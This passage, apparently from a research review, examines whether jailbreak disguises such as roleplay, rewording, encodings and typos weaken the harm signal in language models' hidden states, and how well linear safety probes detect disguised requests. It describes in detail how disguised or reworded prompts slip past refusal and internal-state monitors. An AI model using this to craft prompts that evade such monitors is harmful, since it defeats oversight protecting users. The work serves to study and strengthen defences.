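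Chua and colleagues looked for recognition in the model's reply by averaging hidden states over its first 32 tokens. They found a strong harmfulness signal for persona and rewritten prompts, and a moderate one for prompts hidden in code. The signal was therefore present even for rewritten requests that had scored as harmless before the reply began. But by that stage the model's own text contains the harmful content, so the measurement is weak evidence of whether the model had recognised the request as harmful.

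*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which fill in an answer over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. The answer positions therefore have hidden states before the model has decoded any text. A classifier using those states gave a median score of 0.998 to harmful requests that the model then answered and 0.008 to benign requests that it then refused. A classifier that only predicted refusal would have scored the refused requests higher. However, a tenth of the refused benign requests scored above 0.917, so the classifier did not completely separate harm from refusal.

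*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gives evidence that refusal uses a harm signal. Using 42 matched pairs of requests on one model, OLMo-3 7B, the experiment replaced progressively larger parts of one request's moral representation with those of its twin and measured how far the model's refusal and moral judgement changed. The effect on moral judgement kept growing as the replaced part widened, while the effect on refusal levelled off at about what a single harm direction could achieve. In this model, refusal depends on a harm signal, but about three-quarters of what drives it lies outside the moral representation. This leaves considerable scope for disguised wording to change the reply without affecting the harm signal.

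For harmful prompts disguised as roleplay, Chowdhury and colleagues took the part of the harmful–benign difference that the roleplay had removed at the start of the answer and added it back to the hidden states. The models began to refuse again, even though the roleplay text was still in the prompt. The weakened signal at the start of the answer therefore helps cause the failure. However, the intervention did not change the hidden states at the request, so it does not show that the distinction still present there normally produces refusals.

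## The view that disguise weakens the distinction itself

Chowdhury and colleagues found that roleplay left the difference between harmful and harmless requests largely intact at the words of the request. Other experiments suggest that some disguises act at an earlier stage, by making the hidden states of a harmful prompt more like those of a harmless one. That would leave a smaller difference for whatever produces refusals to act on.

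Retraining a probe on disguised prompts can help decide between the two views. If a disguise only stops recognition from leading to refusal, the retrained probe should separate harmful from harmless disguised prompts about as well as a probe trained on plain prompts separates plain ones. If the disguise weakens the distinction itself, the retrained probe should do worse.

### Disguised prompts just before the reply

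Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Align in Depth*, ran such a test on Llama 3 8B Instruct. They compare a safety-trained model to an image classifier, which an attacker can fool by changing pixels too slightly for a person to notice. They argue that the first few tokens of a reply determine whether the model complies, so it has a fixed amount of computation for judging a prompt of a given length, while the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with length. Safety training therefore can't cover every prompt, and attackers look for the ones it misses.

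The researchers started with harmful requests from AdvBench. A language model rewrote each one as a harmless request, keeping as much of the original wording and sentence structure as possible, and a separate classifier, WildGuard, checked that the result was harmless. The researchers then applied two published disguise methods to both prompts in each pair. They trained linear probes on the hidden states at the last prompt token in every layer, using 10% of the prompts for training and the other 90% for testing.

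The probes classified plain requests almost perfectly. On disguised requests, accuracy fell to around 80%, and errors became roughly ten times as common. Harmful and harmless prompts also became nearly indistinguishable along the principal components, the directions in which the hidden states vary most. Later layers separated disguised harmful prompts from harmless ones better than early layers did.

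At a 1% FPR, a monitor whose retrained probe is 80% accurate would miss about three-quarters of the disguised harmful requests. This estimate assumes two groups of equal size and, as earlier, normally distributed scores. Under these assumptions, an accuracy of 98% means that the group averages are 4.1 standard deviations apart, and 80% means that they are only 1.7 apart. The AUROC would fall from 0.998 to 0.88, and the TPR at 1% FPR from 96% to 26%.

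A threshold shift or an outdated boundary is unlikely to explain the result, because the researchers put the harmless prompts in the same disguise and trained new probes on the disguised text. However, they trained the probes on only 10% of the AdvBench pairs, which is at most 52 harmful and 52 harmless examples. The probes for plain prompts had equally little data and still did well, so a shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation. But disguised prompts probably vary more than plain ones in ways unrelated to harm, and a probe needs more examples to learn to ignore that variation. With more data, the accuracy on disguised prompts might have been higher than 80%.

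Part of the 20-point drop may reflect the loss of a refusal signal, as expected under the rival view. Zhang and colleagues read the hidden states at the last prompt token, where Zhao and colleagues found mainly that signal. With plain requests, the model is about to refuse the harmful one and answer its harmless twin, so a probe can use the signal to tell them apart. The disguised harmful prompts had already succeeded against the model, so it answers them and presumably most of their harmless twins too, and the probe loses the signal. But a probe that relied on refusal alone should have fallen to about 50% accuracy. The probe did better, which suggests that some information about harm still reaches the last prompt token.

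### While the model writes its answer

Even when a disguised prompt looks innocent, a harmful answer to it is openly harmful, so the distinction might recover once the model has written part of that answer and can draw on its own words. Zhang and colleagues tested this with full conversations. They added a third disguise method, collected harmful replies to the harmful prompts and harmless replies to their harmless twins, and trained a separate probe for every layer and token position.

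A harmful reply often opens with text of no practical use, such as a restatement of the task. In the researchers' examples, the substantive content began after about 16, 44 or 187 tokens, depending on which of the three disguises was used. In the standard model, separability declined after these points, once the text was openly harmful. In the final version of the paper, published as *Bleeding Pathways*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues call this decline a fundamental cause of both missed attacks and excessive refusals, because it forces the model to decide early.

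They also measured the probability the model assigned to each successive token of a harmful reply. The first token was by far the least probable. From the second to the eighth token, the safety-trained Llama 3 assigned the harmful text about the same probability as the version without safety training did, and sometimes a higher one. Safety training apparently made a harmful reply hard to start but did little to stop one already under way.

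Differences in method and timing may explain why Zhang and colleagues found a fading signal, while Chua and colleagues found a strong harmfulness signal over the first 32 tokens of many replies. Chua and colleagues averaged 32 hidden states and compared the result with a fixed direction, while Zhang and colleagues fitted a new probe at each position. For two of the three disguises, the first 32 tokens also come before the substantive content, and so before the decline.

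The decline may also have a cause unrelated to harm. Replies tend to open in similar ways, so the tenth token has a similar role in each. By the two-hundredth token, one reply may be in the middle of a list while another is finishing a sentence. Hidden states carry much information about the next word, so these differences add variation that makes harmful and harmless prompts harder to separate with a probe for a single position. Averaging over neighbouring tokens would reduce this variation.

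Zhang and colleagues then trained the model to keep harmful and harmless text apart. Their method, DeepAlign, adjusts layers 21 to 30. It pushes hidden states in harmful conversations towards those of a safe reply and holds the hidden states of harmless conversations in place. The trained model separated harmful from harmless replies better in the later part of the text. The three disguise methods had succeeded on 90% to 95% of requests against the original model. After training, two of them never succeeded and the third succeeded on 6%. Refusals of harmless but alarming requests from OR-Bench fell slightly, from 11.9% to 10.1%, so the model did not achieve this by refusing more in general.

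When the researchers left out the part of the training that acts on the harmful text already written, separability fell and two disguises succeeded again, on 86% and 96% of requests. Separability and resistance to disguise rose and fell together, as this view predicts. But the training also pushed the hidden states directly towards ones that lead to a safe reply. That push alone could have produced the refusals, with better separability as a side effect.

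### Requests that the model cannot read

Encoded text allows a cleaner test, because an experimenter can hold the prompt and the probe fixed and change only how well the model can read the text. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to detect harmful requests about biology, using plain conversations. They then rewrote the users' text in five encodings that are rare in ordinary training data and applied the probes unchanged.

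The AUROC was close to 0.60, so the probes did little better than guessing. The researchers then taught the model to read each encoding by training an adapter, a small set of additional weights, for 1,000 steps on encoded chat conversations and worked examples of the encoding. With the adapter in place, the same frozen probes reached an AUROC of up to 0.9885, compared with 0.9990 on plain text. The pattern was consistent across four types of probe and all five encodings, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.67 before the training and 0.965 to 0.989 after it.

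The most natural explanation is that harmful and harmless prompts are separable to the extent that the model can interpret them. When it cannot interpret a request, it does not represent the harmful meaning that a safety probe would detect. Once it can, the distinction must reappear in nearly the same place as for plain text, because the old probes still worked. The adapter was trained on general chat data, so this training is unlikely to have taught the model a new way of representing biological harm.

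The encoded characters were the same before and after the training, so a probe that responded only to those characters could not have produced this result. The signal therefore depends on the model understanding the text. But the probe might still be detecting vocabulary rather than the user's intent, because a model that decodes a message may internally recover the original words.

He and colleagues obtained a similar result with translation, which replaces most of the words. A probe trained only on English conversations had an AUROC of 0.9988 on other English conversations and 0.9966 on conversations in other languages. Training on all languages raised the second figure only to 0.9974. The distinction held, apparently because Llama 3.1 could process both versions. Some of the agreement may come from technical terms that look alike in many languages.

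These AUROC values are so high partly because the comparison is easy. The harmful conversations in the main biological test set come from deliberate attempts to defeat a safety system, while the harmless ones are ordinary exchanges from a public chat collection. Differences in length or format might also explain why some probes scored above 0.60 on text the model could not read. The recovery after training is also less complete than it looks. If the scores were normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.9990 would mean catching 98% of harmful conversations at a 1% false positive rate, and 0.9885 would mean catching 81%.

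A probe's failure on unreadable text is also less worrying than its failure on readable text, because a model that does not understand a request can hardly give a useful answer. When Zhang and colleagues tested the original Llama 3, an attack based on encoded text succeeded on 17% of requests, compared with at least 90% for the three readable disguises described above. This difference is only suggestive, because the attacks varied in other ways and an automatic judge may miss harmful content in an encoded reply.

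The dangerous cases lie between these extremes, where a model can answer a request but represents its harm only faintly or too late. Zhang and colleagues describe disguises that work this way: the model starts a task that appears harmless and recovers the harmful request only as it writes. He and colleagues measured the two extremes, before and after the model learned to read. Testing the model at several points during training would show whether the harm signal returns before or after the ability to answer. If the ability to answer returned first, the model could, for a time, comply with a request that its hidden states barely marked as harmful.

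### How much depends on a few words

Most disguises and spelling mistakes leave a prompt partly readable, so it matters how much of the text a model needs to keep a distinction. The masking experiment by Saglam and colleagues is relevant, though it covered scientific topics and did not measure harm. Most pairs of fields remained separable up to a masking threshold of 50% to 60%, and they conclude that information about the field is spread across implicit cues, such as sentence structure and typical phrasing, rather than concentrated in a small set of keywords. Above 60%, the remaining text was so generic that it could have come from any technical subject. The separation therefore began to fail at about the point where a human reader would also lose track of the topic, which fits the idea that separability depends on how well the text can be understood.

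Computer science and electrical engineering, which share much of their vocabulary, failed the test with only 10% of words masked. The underlying change may have been small, since the test allowed no errors and a single abstract on the wrong side of the boundary would have been enough to fail it. In other models, this was typically the pair that failed even when no words were masked.

By analogy, the effect of a disturbance on harmful prompts should depend on which harmless prompts they are compared with. AdvBench and Alpaca are like two distant fields, so losing a few words might matter little. A harmful request and a closely matched harmless one on the same subject are more like computer science and electrical engineering. The two requests may differ in only one or two words, and masking or misspelling those words could remove most of the difference. This would help explain why separability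 can look robust in one experiment and fragile in another.

The analogy is limited because an abstract can run to hundreds of tokens and indicate its subject many times, whereas a plain harmful request is usually short. Masking also destroys information, while a successful disguise has to leave the request recoverable so that the model can answer it. In that respect, masking is more like an encoding the model cannot read than a rewording.

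### Where plain and disguised prompts lie

Saglam and colleagues also compared harmful and harmless prompts directly. They took four kinds of prompt from WildJailbreak: plain harmless, plain harmful, disguised harmful, and harmless prompts written in the same elaborate style as the disguised ones. For each kind they collected the final-layer hidden states, then measured how far apart the resulting clouds of points were using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the points of one cloud would have to move to match another.

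In every chat model Saglam and colleagues tested, the hidden states of plain harmful and plain harmless prompts were well separated, and both were clearly distinct from those of the two groups written in the elaborate style. Those two groups overlapped, so a disguised harmful prompt tended to have hidden states more like those of a harmless prompt in the same style than those of a plain harmful request. Saglam and colleagues link this overlap to the models often answering the disguised harmful prompts and sometimes treating the elaborate harmless ones as harmful.

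One would expect this geometry if disguise weakened the distinction, but clouds that overlap overall may still be separable along one direction, especially in thousands of dimensions. The Wasserstein distance depends on every direction, so large variation in style can hide a small but consistent difference in harmfulness.

The researchers found such a difference with their own classifier, a six-layer neural network trained on the final-layer hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B to sort prompts into the four groups. It was 94% accurate, and its AUROC for harmful against harmless prompts was 0.9813. Its success shows that the final layer still held a good deal of information about harm, although the network is not a linear probe.

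The AUROC is less informative about the overlapping groups. The set that Saglam and colleagues used to test refusals had 1,000 plain harmless prompts and only 210 harmless ones in the elaborate style. If the AUROC comes from the same mixture, 83% of the harmless prompts behind it are plain. If the classifier ranked all of those below every harmful prompt, it would need an AUROC of only 0.89 on the elaborate harmless prompts to reach 0.9813 overall. Its average F1 score over the four groups was 0.877, well below its accuracy, which also suggests that it did worse on at least one of the smaller groups. When the researchers used it as a filter, it blocked more of the elaborate harmless prompts than the unfiltered model refused. The distinction was probably harder to read where the groups overlap, but it had not disappeared.

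### Understood, detected and still answered

Adding the classifier as a filter cut the number of harmful responses by more than half. In the cases it caught, Llama 3.1 8B would have complied even though its final hidden state, just before the first word of the reply, held enough information to identify the request as harmful. The 80% accuracy that Zhang and colleagues measured poses the same difficulty for this view. All of those harmful prompts had succeeded, yet a linear probe trained on about a hundred examples could still recognise most of them. If disguises work by weakening the distinction, they must still leave a signal that a simple classifier can find.

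Supporters of this view could reply that the model's refusal mechanism works more like a frozen probe, fixed after safety training, whereas researchers fit their classifiers to disguised prompts. A disguise could make harmful prompts harder to distinguish along the directions that the refusal mechanism uses but leave them easy to distinguish along others. The distinction would then be weaker for the model even though a researcher could still find it. This account is plausible for rewritten requests, which lost much of their score on the original harmfulness direction in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues and of Chua and colleagues. It fits roleplay less well, given what Chowdhury and colleagues found.

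The reply does not cover undisguised requests. In all three models that Zhao and colleagues studied, most of the plainly worded harmful requests that the model answered still had a positive harmfulness score. In an earlier paper, *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues used simple classifiers on intermediate hidden states and concluded that models learn ethical concepts during pre-training, before developers train them to refuse. A model at that stage can already tell malicious inputs from normal ones but has not been trained to refuse them, so it can comply without losing the distinction.

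## The view that the separation lies largely in the wording

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *False Sense of Security* that probes separating harmful from harmless prompts mostly learn superficial cues, namely stock ways of phrasing a request and alarming words, rather than harm itself. If they are right, a disguise that changes the phrasing could defeat a probe even though the model understands the request just as well. A probe that kept working after a few typos would also be poor evidence that the model had recognised the harm, because typos leave the phrasing mostly intact.

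### Familiar and unfamiliar collections

Wang and colleagues trained SVMs on the last token's hidden state in the last layer of seven chat models. The models were from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families and had 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each SVM to separate one collection of harmful prompts from one collection of harmless prompts, and held out 20% of the prompts for testing. Every SVM classified more than 98% of the held-out prompts correctly.

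The researchers then tested probes on collections that were not used in training. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The new collections were AdvBench and HarmBench, which contain harmful requests, and Dolly, which contains harmless ones. The table shows some of the reported accuracies, converted into the percentage of prompts that the probe flagged as harmful.

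| Model | Harmful training set | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | BeaverTailsEval | 20.8 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | BeaverTailsEval | 16.0 | 30.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 11.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

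A reliable probe would flag almost all of HarmBench and AdvBench and almost none of Dolly. The best result for any model was flagging 43.4% of AdvBench. Larger models were not consistently better, and Llama 3.1 70B did worse than the 8B version on both harmful sets.

Probes trained with BeaverTailsEval missed most AdvBench prompts at every layer tested. Across three models, they caught 23% to 33% from the first layer, 32% to 46% from a middle layer and 34% to 43% from the last. The first-layer probes were still 94% to 98% accurate on prompts of the kind they were trained on, so the harmful and harmless training collections must differ in ways that take very little processing to detect.

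Wang and colleagues also compared the three chat models with their base versions, from before instruction or safety training. They describe the chat models as slightly better on unfamiliar prompts, but their figures show this only for Gemma. The base versions of Llama and Qwen caught more of the AdvBench prompts than the chat versions, by 5.0 and 2.3 percentage points respectively.

### A classifier that only counts words

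If probes use what the model understands, they should do better than a method that sees only the text. Wang and colleagues chose Naive Bayes for this text-only baseline. It counts how often each word or short phrase w appears in the harmful and harmless training prompts, then scores a new prompt by

log [P(harmful) / P(harmless)] + Σ n(w) · log [P(w | harmful) / P(w | harmless)]

where n(w) is the number of times w occurs in the new prompt. Phrases that are more common in harmful prompts raise the score, and the method knows nothing else about language. On familiar prompts its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100%, and it was above 95% for most pairs of collections.

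Similar accuracy doesn't show that the two methods rely on the same cues. When a classifier based on word counts already scores close to 100%, even a perfect detector of harm could do only slightly better. But the comparison does show that high accuracy on these collections is no evidence that a probe detects harm. Running Naive Bayes on the unfamiliar collections too would have been more informative, but Wang and colleagues report its results only on familiar ones.

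### The same sentences without the harm

In the next experiment, Wang and colleagues removed the harmful content from prompts but kept the phrasing. They told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to replace dangerous terms with harmless ones that looked or sounded similar and to preserve the grammar and length. In their example, a question about making a bomb becomes one about making "a bread". They then had the same model paraphrase the cleaned prompts. The table shows the accuracy of probes trained on Alpaca and AdvBench. For the cleaned prompts and their paraphrases, the correct answer is "harmless".

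| Model | Original data | Cleaned AdvBench | Cleaned and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The Llama probe classified 79.4% of the cleaned prompts as harmful. Across three models, four harmful collections and two harmless ones, accuracy on cleaned prompts was never above 37%. Paraphrasing the cleaned HarmBench prompts raised accuracy to between 90.5% and 100%, much the same effect as with AdvBench.

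The effect of paraphrasing is the best evidence for this view, because both versions of each prompt are harmless and only the phrasing has changed. The probes also flagged most prompts after the dangerous words were replaced, which suggests that phrasing mattered more than alarming vocabulary in these collections. However, some of the substitutions are odd. The instructions to GPT-4o suggest turning "launder money" into "lauder clothes", and Wang and colleagues do not report checking whether the results read as harmless.

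They also did not paraphrase the original harmful prompts to check whether the probes would still catch them. Catching them would have shown that the probes used the harm as well as the phrasing, while missing them would have shown that the probes detected little besides phrasing. An OpenAI model wrote most of Alpaca's instructions, so GPT-4o's paraphrases may have scored as harmless partly because they resembled Alpaca.

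To test whether alarming words trigger the probes, Wang and colleagues ran them on the safe prompts in XSTest, and the probes flagged 40% to 80% of these prompts. However, the prompts are questions, so a probe trained on harmful questions might flag them for their form alone. Distinguishing between the two explanations requires prompts with matched words.

Other classifiers failed in the same way. On Gemma 3 4B, an SVM, a logistic probe and a small neural network were all 99.0% accurate on familiar prompts but only about 23% to 30% on cleaned ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing. That conclusion is too strong, because all three classifiers were trained on the same data.

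### What the training data taught the probes

In the tests on unfamiliar collections, the harmful training prompts were mainly questions and the harmless ones mainly commands. A probe that had learned only to tell questions from commands would do very well on held-out prompts from the same collections. But it would miss most of AdvBench and HarmBench, which are mostly commands, and flag some of Dolly, which includes ordinary questions. Wang and colleagues found roughly this pattern.

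A simple geometric model shows that this can happen even when a language model represents harm clearly. Suppose that a change of form moves the hidden state a distance F in one direction, and that harm moves it a distance M in a perpendicular direction. The harmless training prompts lie at (0, 0) and the harmful ones, which also have a different form, at (F, M). An SVM puts its boundary halfway between the two points, at right angles to the line joining them. On a scale where harmless training prompts score 0 and harmful ones 1, two new kinds of prompt get these scores:

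- harmless prompt in the harmful form: F² / (F² + M²)
- harmful prompt in the harmless form: M² / (F² + M²)

If F is twice M, the harmless prompt scores 0.8 and the harmful one 0.2, so a probe with a cut-off of 0.5 flags the harmless prompt and misses the harmful one. Yet within each form, harmful prompts always score 0.2 higher than harmless ones, and a boundary across the harm direction would separate every prompt correctly. The SVM did not find that boundary because form and harm always varied together in its training data.

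The difference in form can be as small as a full stop. AdvBench's commands usually end without one, whereas Alpaca's usually have one, so the final token of the user's text may be enough to reveal the label. Chang and colleagues found that in 71 of 75 pretraining runs of their small models, the last token of the instruction explained how prompts scored along the harmfulness direction. This also matters for other experiments that read harmfulness at the last instruction token, including Zhao and colleagues'.

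The remedy is to include both forms in both classes. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) did this for probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested. When the test prompts were in benchmark style and the ordinary prompts were casual, probes reached nearly 100% accuracy just by using the format. The researchers therefore added casual test prompts and benchmark-style ordinary prompts, so that format no longer predicted the label. Kale and Vishwanath did something similar for prompt injection, adding a copy of each formatted attack without the injected instruction.

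Some earlier studies of harmful prompts had already controlled for form. For *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo generate pairs of questions beginning "How to", with the same verb in each pair. After filtering and checking, they kept 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions. In one pair, the harmful question was about capturing a person and the harmless one was about capturing moments with a camera. The two groups averaged 14.0 and 13.8 tokens. The researchers read the last token in the top layer, as Wang and colleagues later did, and reduced each hidden state to two principal components. Even with these matched questions, a straight line largely separated the two groups in eight chat models.

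*HSF* (2024) took a similar precaution, using harmless versions of 100 AdvBench prompts that were close to the originals in length. Zheng and colleagues' result shows that separation doesn't require a difference between questions and commands, but apart from the verb, the vocabulary in their pairs still differs, so word choice could account for the separation.

### Lost order or a misplaced threshold

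Wang and colleagues report accuracy but not AUROC. AdvBench contains only harmful prompts, so accuracy on it is the share of prompts that scored above the cut-off. A low figure could mean that the scores of harmful and harmless prompts overlapped, or only that the scores had shifted relative to the cut-off while the two groups stayed separate.

The Dolly results make it possible to say a little more. Suppose that a probe flags a share x of the harmless prompts and a share y of the harmful ones. If we pick one prompt of each kind, the harmful prompt is above the cut-off and the harmless one below it with probability y(1 − x), and these pairs are certainly in the right order. With probability x(1 − y) the positions are reversed, and the order is certainly wrong. AUROC must therefore satisfy

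y(1 − x) ≤ AUROC ≤ 1 − x(1 − y)

For the Llama 3.1 8B probe trained on BeaverTailsEval, the AUROC for AdvBench against Dolly is between 0.36 and 0.92. For the Gemma 3 27B probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions, the AUROC for HarmBench against Dolly is between 0 and 0.90. Both probes must have lost some of their ranking of harmful prompts above harmless ones, but how much is unknown. In nine of the fourteen combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a smaller share of HarmBench than of Dolly, which a threshold shift alone could not produce.

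The AUROC is even less certain for the cleaned prompts. If the Llama probe caught 99.5% of the original AdvBench prompts and flagged 79.4% of the cleaned ones, the AUROC between them could be anything from 0.2 to more than 0.99. Results for prompt injection show that a high value is plausible. In two sets of tests by Kale and Vishwanath, a standard probe flagged 80% and 70% of the attack-free copies at its default threshold, but its AUROC for separating real attacks from those copies was 0.87 and 0.90.

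A detector can also miss almost all attacks even when it usually scores them higher than harmless prompts. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tested detectors that use model internals, with thresholds intended to flag 5% of ordinary user prompts. For one family of attacks, AUROC was 0.942 on Llama 2 and 0.918 on Llama 3, but the detector caught only 11.4% of the attacks on Llama 2 and 0.2% on Llama 3.

*Prompted to Discriminate*, partly a response to Wang and colleagues, reports AUROC for these collections. Its probes were trained on a wide range of datasets, excluding the one being tested.

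| Model | AdvBench AUROC | AdvBench TPR at 1% FPR | HarmBench AUROC | HarmBench TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.983 | 77.7% | 0.809 | 24.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.987 | 60.8% | 0.891 | 31.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.980 | 21.0% | 0.851 | 16.8% |

With this training, the probes almost always ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones on AdvBench, but did so less reliably on HarmBench. Detection at a low false-alarm rate was much worse, particularly for Gemma. Wang and colleagues used different probes, so the AUROC missing from their results cannot be inferred from these figures. The figures do show that a linear probe does not necessarily rank unfamiliar prompts poorly.

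### Training on many collections

The benefit of broader training is easiest to see at a fixed threshold. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, as Wang and colleagues did, but trained the probe on sixteen datasets and tested it on a seventeenth. The probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench, compared with 15.2% and 41.7% in Wang and colleagues' experiments. It also made fewer errors on Dolly, flagging only 0.4% when Dolly was held out. A lower threshold could not have produced both improvements. The probe still caught only 42.8% of HarmBench.

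Training a probe on more datasets doesn't guarantee that it learns to detect harm, because some of the other datasets may share AdvBench's phrasing. Fomin found that a linear classifier using the same layer could tell which dataset a prompt came from with 89% accuracy. Several datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so recognising one of them was enough to predict the label.

Fomin tested whether such shortcuts explained why AUROC fell from 0.996 on familiar datasets to 0.912 on excluded ones. Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks hidden states into features that are easier to interpret. Let w be a feature's weight in the full probe and w⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight when dataset i is left out of training. The feature's retention is the smallest value of w⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / w over all datasets. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 0.5 and counted as shortcuts.

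Removing those 14 features lowered AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, apparently because other features compensated. Fomin therefore does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Removing the 16 directions that best identified the datasets slightly worsened performance on held-out datasets, which suggests that some of them also carry information about harm. David and colleagues, who also tested on whole held-out datasets, similarly conclude that probes learn a mixture of the user's intent and each dataset's surface features.

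### What the model itself represents

There is strong evidence that the probes Wang and colleagues trained depended heavily on wording. Wang and colleagues reject the further conclusion that the models have no representation of harm. When they asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was malicious, at least 96.5% of the answers were correct on AdvBench, HarmBench, Alpaca and Dolly. The models therefore had enough information to classify prompts that the probes misclassified. However, these collections are easy to tell apart, so correct answers on them do not show that the models would recognise harm without relying on the wording.

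Wang and colleagues also plotted the hidden states along their main directions of variation, and the harmful prompts overlapped with their cleaned versions. They take this as a sign that structure influences the representations more than meaning does. But this overlap, like the one Saglam and colleagues measured, does not rule out a smaller difference in the hidden states related to harm.

Asking the model to classify a prompt may also change what a probe can read. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, the researchers added an instruction to label the input as malicious or benign, then trained and tested probes at the end of that instruction. On Llama, the AUROC for HarmBench rose from 0.81 to 0.91, and detection at a 1% false positive rate rose from 24.2% to 44.8%. With the meaningless labels A and B, AUROC rose almost as much, to 0.90, but detection fell to 4.5%.

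Attack vocabulary in the added instruction can't explain the rise in AUROC, since instructions A and B contain none. But the prompt still contained the user's own words, so the probe could have been using those. The researchers therefore don't claim that the probe detects actual harmfulness.

A model's behaviour can also depend on the form of a request. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) compared models given safety training on harmful questions with models trained on the same requests rewritten as instructions. The models trained on questions complied with harmful instructions more often, so their safety training had carried over only partly from questions such as "How do I break into a house?" to instructions such as "Write a guide to breaking into a house."

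## What misspelled words do to the separation

If probes depend heavily on wording, a few spelling mistakes might make them less accurate. In *Character-level perturbations amplify LLM jailbreak attacks*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) altered harmful keywords in AdvBench requests. David and colleagues report that probe accuracy fell from about 95% to about 80% in that study, on four open models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, and the 7B and 13B versions of Vicuna. Accuracy alone does not show whether the separation weakened or the scores shifted relative to the probe's threshold. Ordinary typing mistakes may also reduce accuracy less, because they don't target harmful keywords. David and colleagues tested ordinary mistakes and measured their effect on the hidden states as well as on the probes.

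### How far one typo moves a hidden state

David and colleagues took 100 everyday prompts of 100 to 300 words and replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, at up to four positions per prompt. They chose typos that left the number of tokens in the word unchanged, so the measurements reflect a swapped token and not a word split into more tokens. They then compared the hidden states of the clean and misspelled versions at four layers each in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B.

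At the misspelled token, the hidden state rotated by 43° to 56° on average, depending on the model and layer, while its length hardly changed. There was no consistent trend from early to late layers. The disturbance faded quickly along the prompt. About ten tokens after the typo, the rotation in Llama was less than 15% of its original size, and the other two models showed similar decay, apart from some bumps in Qwen3's middle layers. Adding a second typo made the disturbance after it up to twice as large as with one.

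A likely reason for the decay is that later tokens draw on the whole prompt so far, most of which is still intact. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, identified neurons and attention heads that become especially active when the input contains typos. Neurons in the middle layers appeared to be mainly responsible for correcting typos from the wider context, and the heads drew on that context broadly instead of concentrating on particular tokens. The same components also helped the models process correctly spelled text.

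David and colleagues' probe reads the hidden state at the marker that closes the user's turn, so only rotation at that marker affects it. They say in their discussion that ordinary typing variation rotates the hidden state there by 43° to 56°, but their table for Llama's layer 31 gives much smaller angles. The last column below converts each angle into a distance, as a fraction of the hidden state's length R.

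| Change to the prompt | Tokens before the marker | Rotation at the marker | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing space | 10 | 3.4° | 0.06 R |
| Neighbouring-key typo | 10 | 4.7° | 0.08 R |
| Question mark becomes a full stop | 1 | 7.9° | 0.14 R |
| Question mark becomes a slash | 1 | 26.4° | 0.46 R |
| A different prompt altogether | – | 34.6° | 0.59 R |

The larger rotations can occur at the marker when the message is short. Misspelling the country in "What is the capital of France?" rotated the hidden state at the marker by 44.2°, and in David and colleagues' three other short examples it rotated by 31° to 46°. Many test prompts in safety research, including those in AdvBench, are a single sentence, so a typo is rarely far from the end.

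The conversion from angle to distance uses the chord formula. Let x be the clean hidden state and x′ the disturbed one, both of length R, with an angle θ between them. They form two equal sides of a triangle, and the third side is the distance between them. A line from the corner at the origin to the middle of the third side cuts θ in half and makes two right-angled triangles, each with a short side of R sin(θ/2). The full distance is therefore

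‖x′ − x‖ = 2R sin(θ/2)

A linear probe's score changes by w·(x′ − x), which is at most ‖w‖ · 2R sin(θ/2), where w includes any rescaling of the hidden state before the probe. This is why David and colleagues report angles instead of cosine similarities. A rotation of 30° can move the score about three times as far as one of 10°, but their cosines, 0.87 and 0.98, differ little.

The formula gives only an upper limit, which the score reaches when the hidden state moves exactly along the probe's direction. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, a random movement typically has only 1/64 of its length along any given line. A large rotation may therefore barely change the score, while a rotation of a few degrees can push a prompt over the threshold if it moves the hidden state along the probe's direction.

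The distance the hidden states move is also a poor predictor of how well the model handles disturbed wording. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) averaged the hidden states over all tokens of a prompt and measured the difference between clean and disturbed versions at each layer as one minus the cosine similarity. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma 2 9B, the initial difference shrank by between a fifth and three fifths by the last layer. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, it grew with depth for nearly every kind of disturbance. For neighbouring-key typos in mathematics problems, the final difference was 0.082 in Llama 3 (an angle of about 23°) and 0.020 in Phi-3.5 (about 11°).

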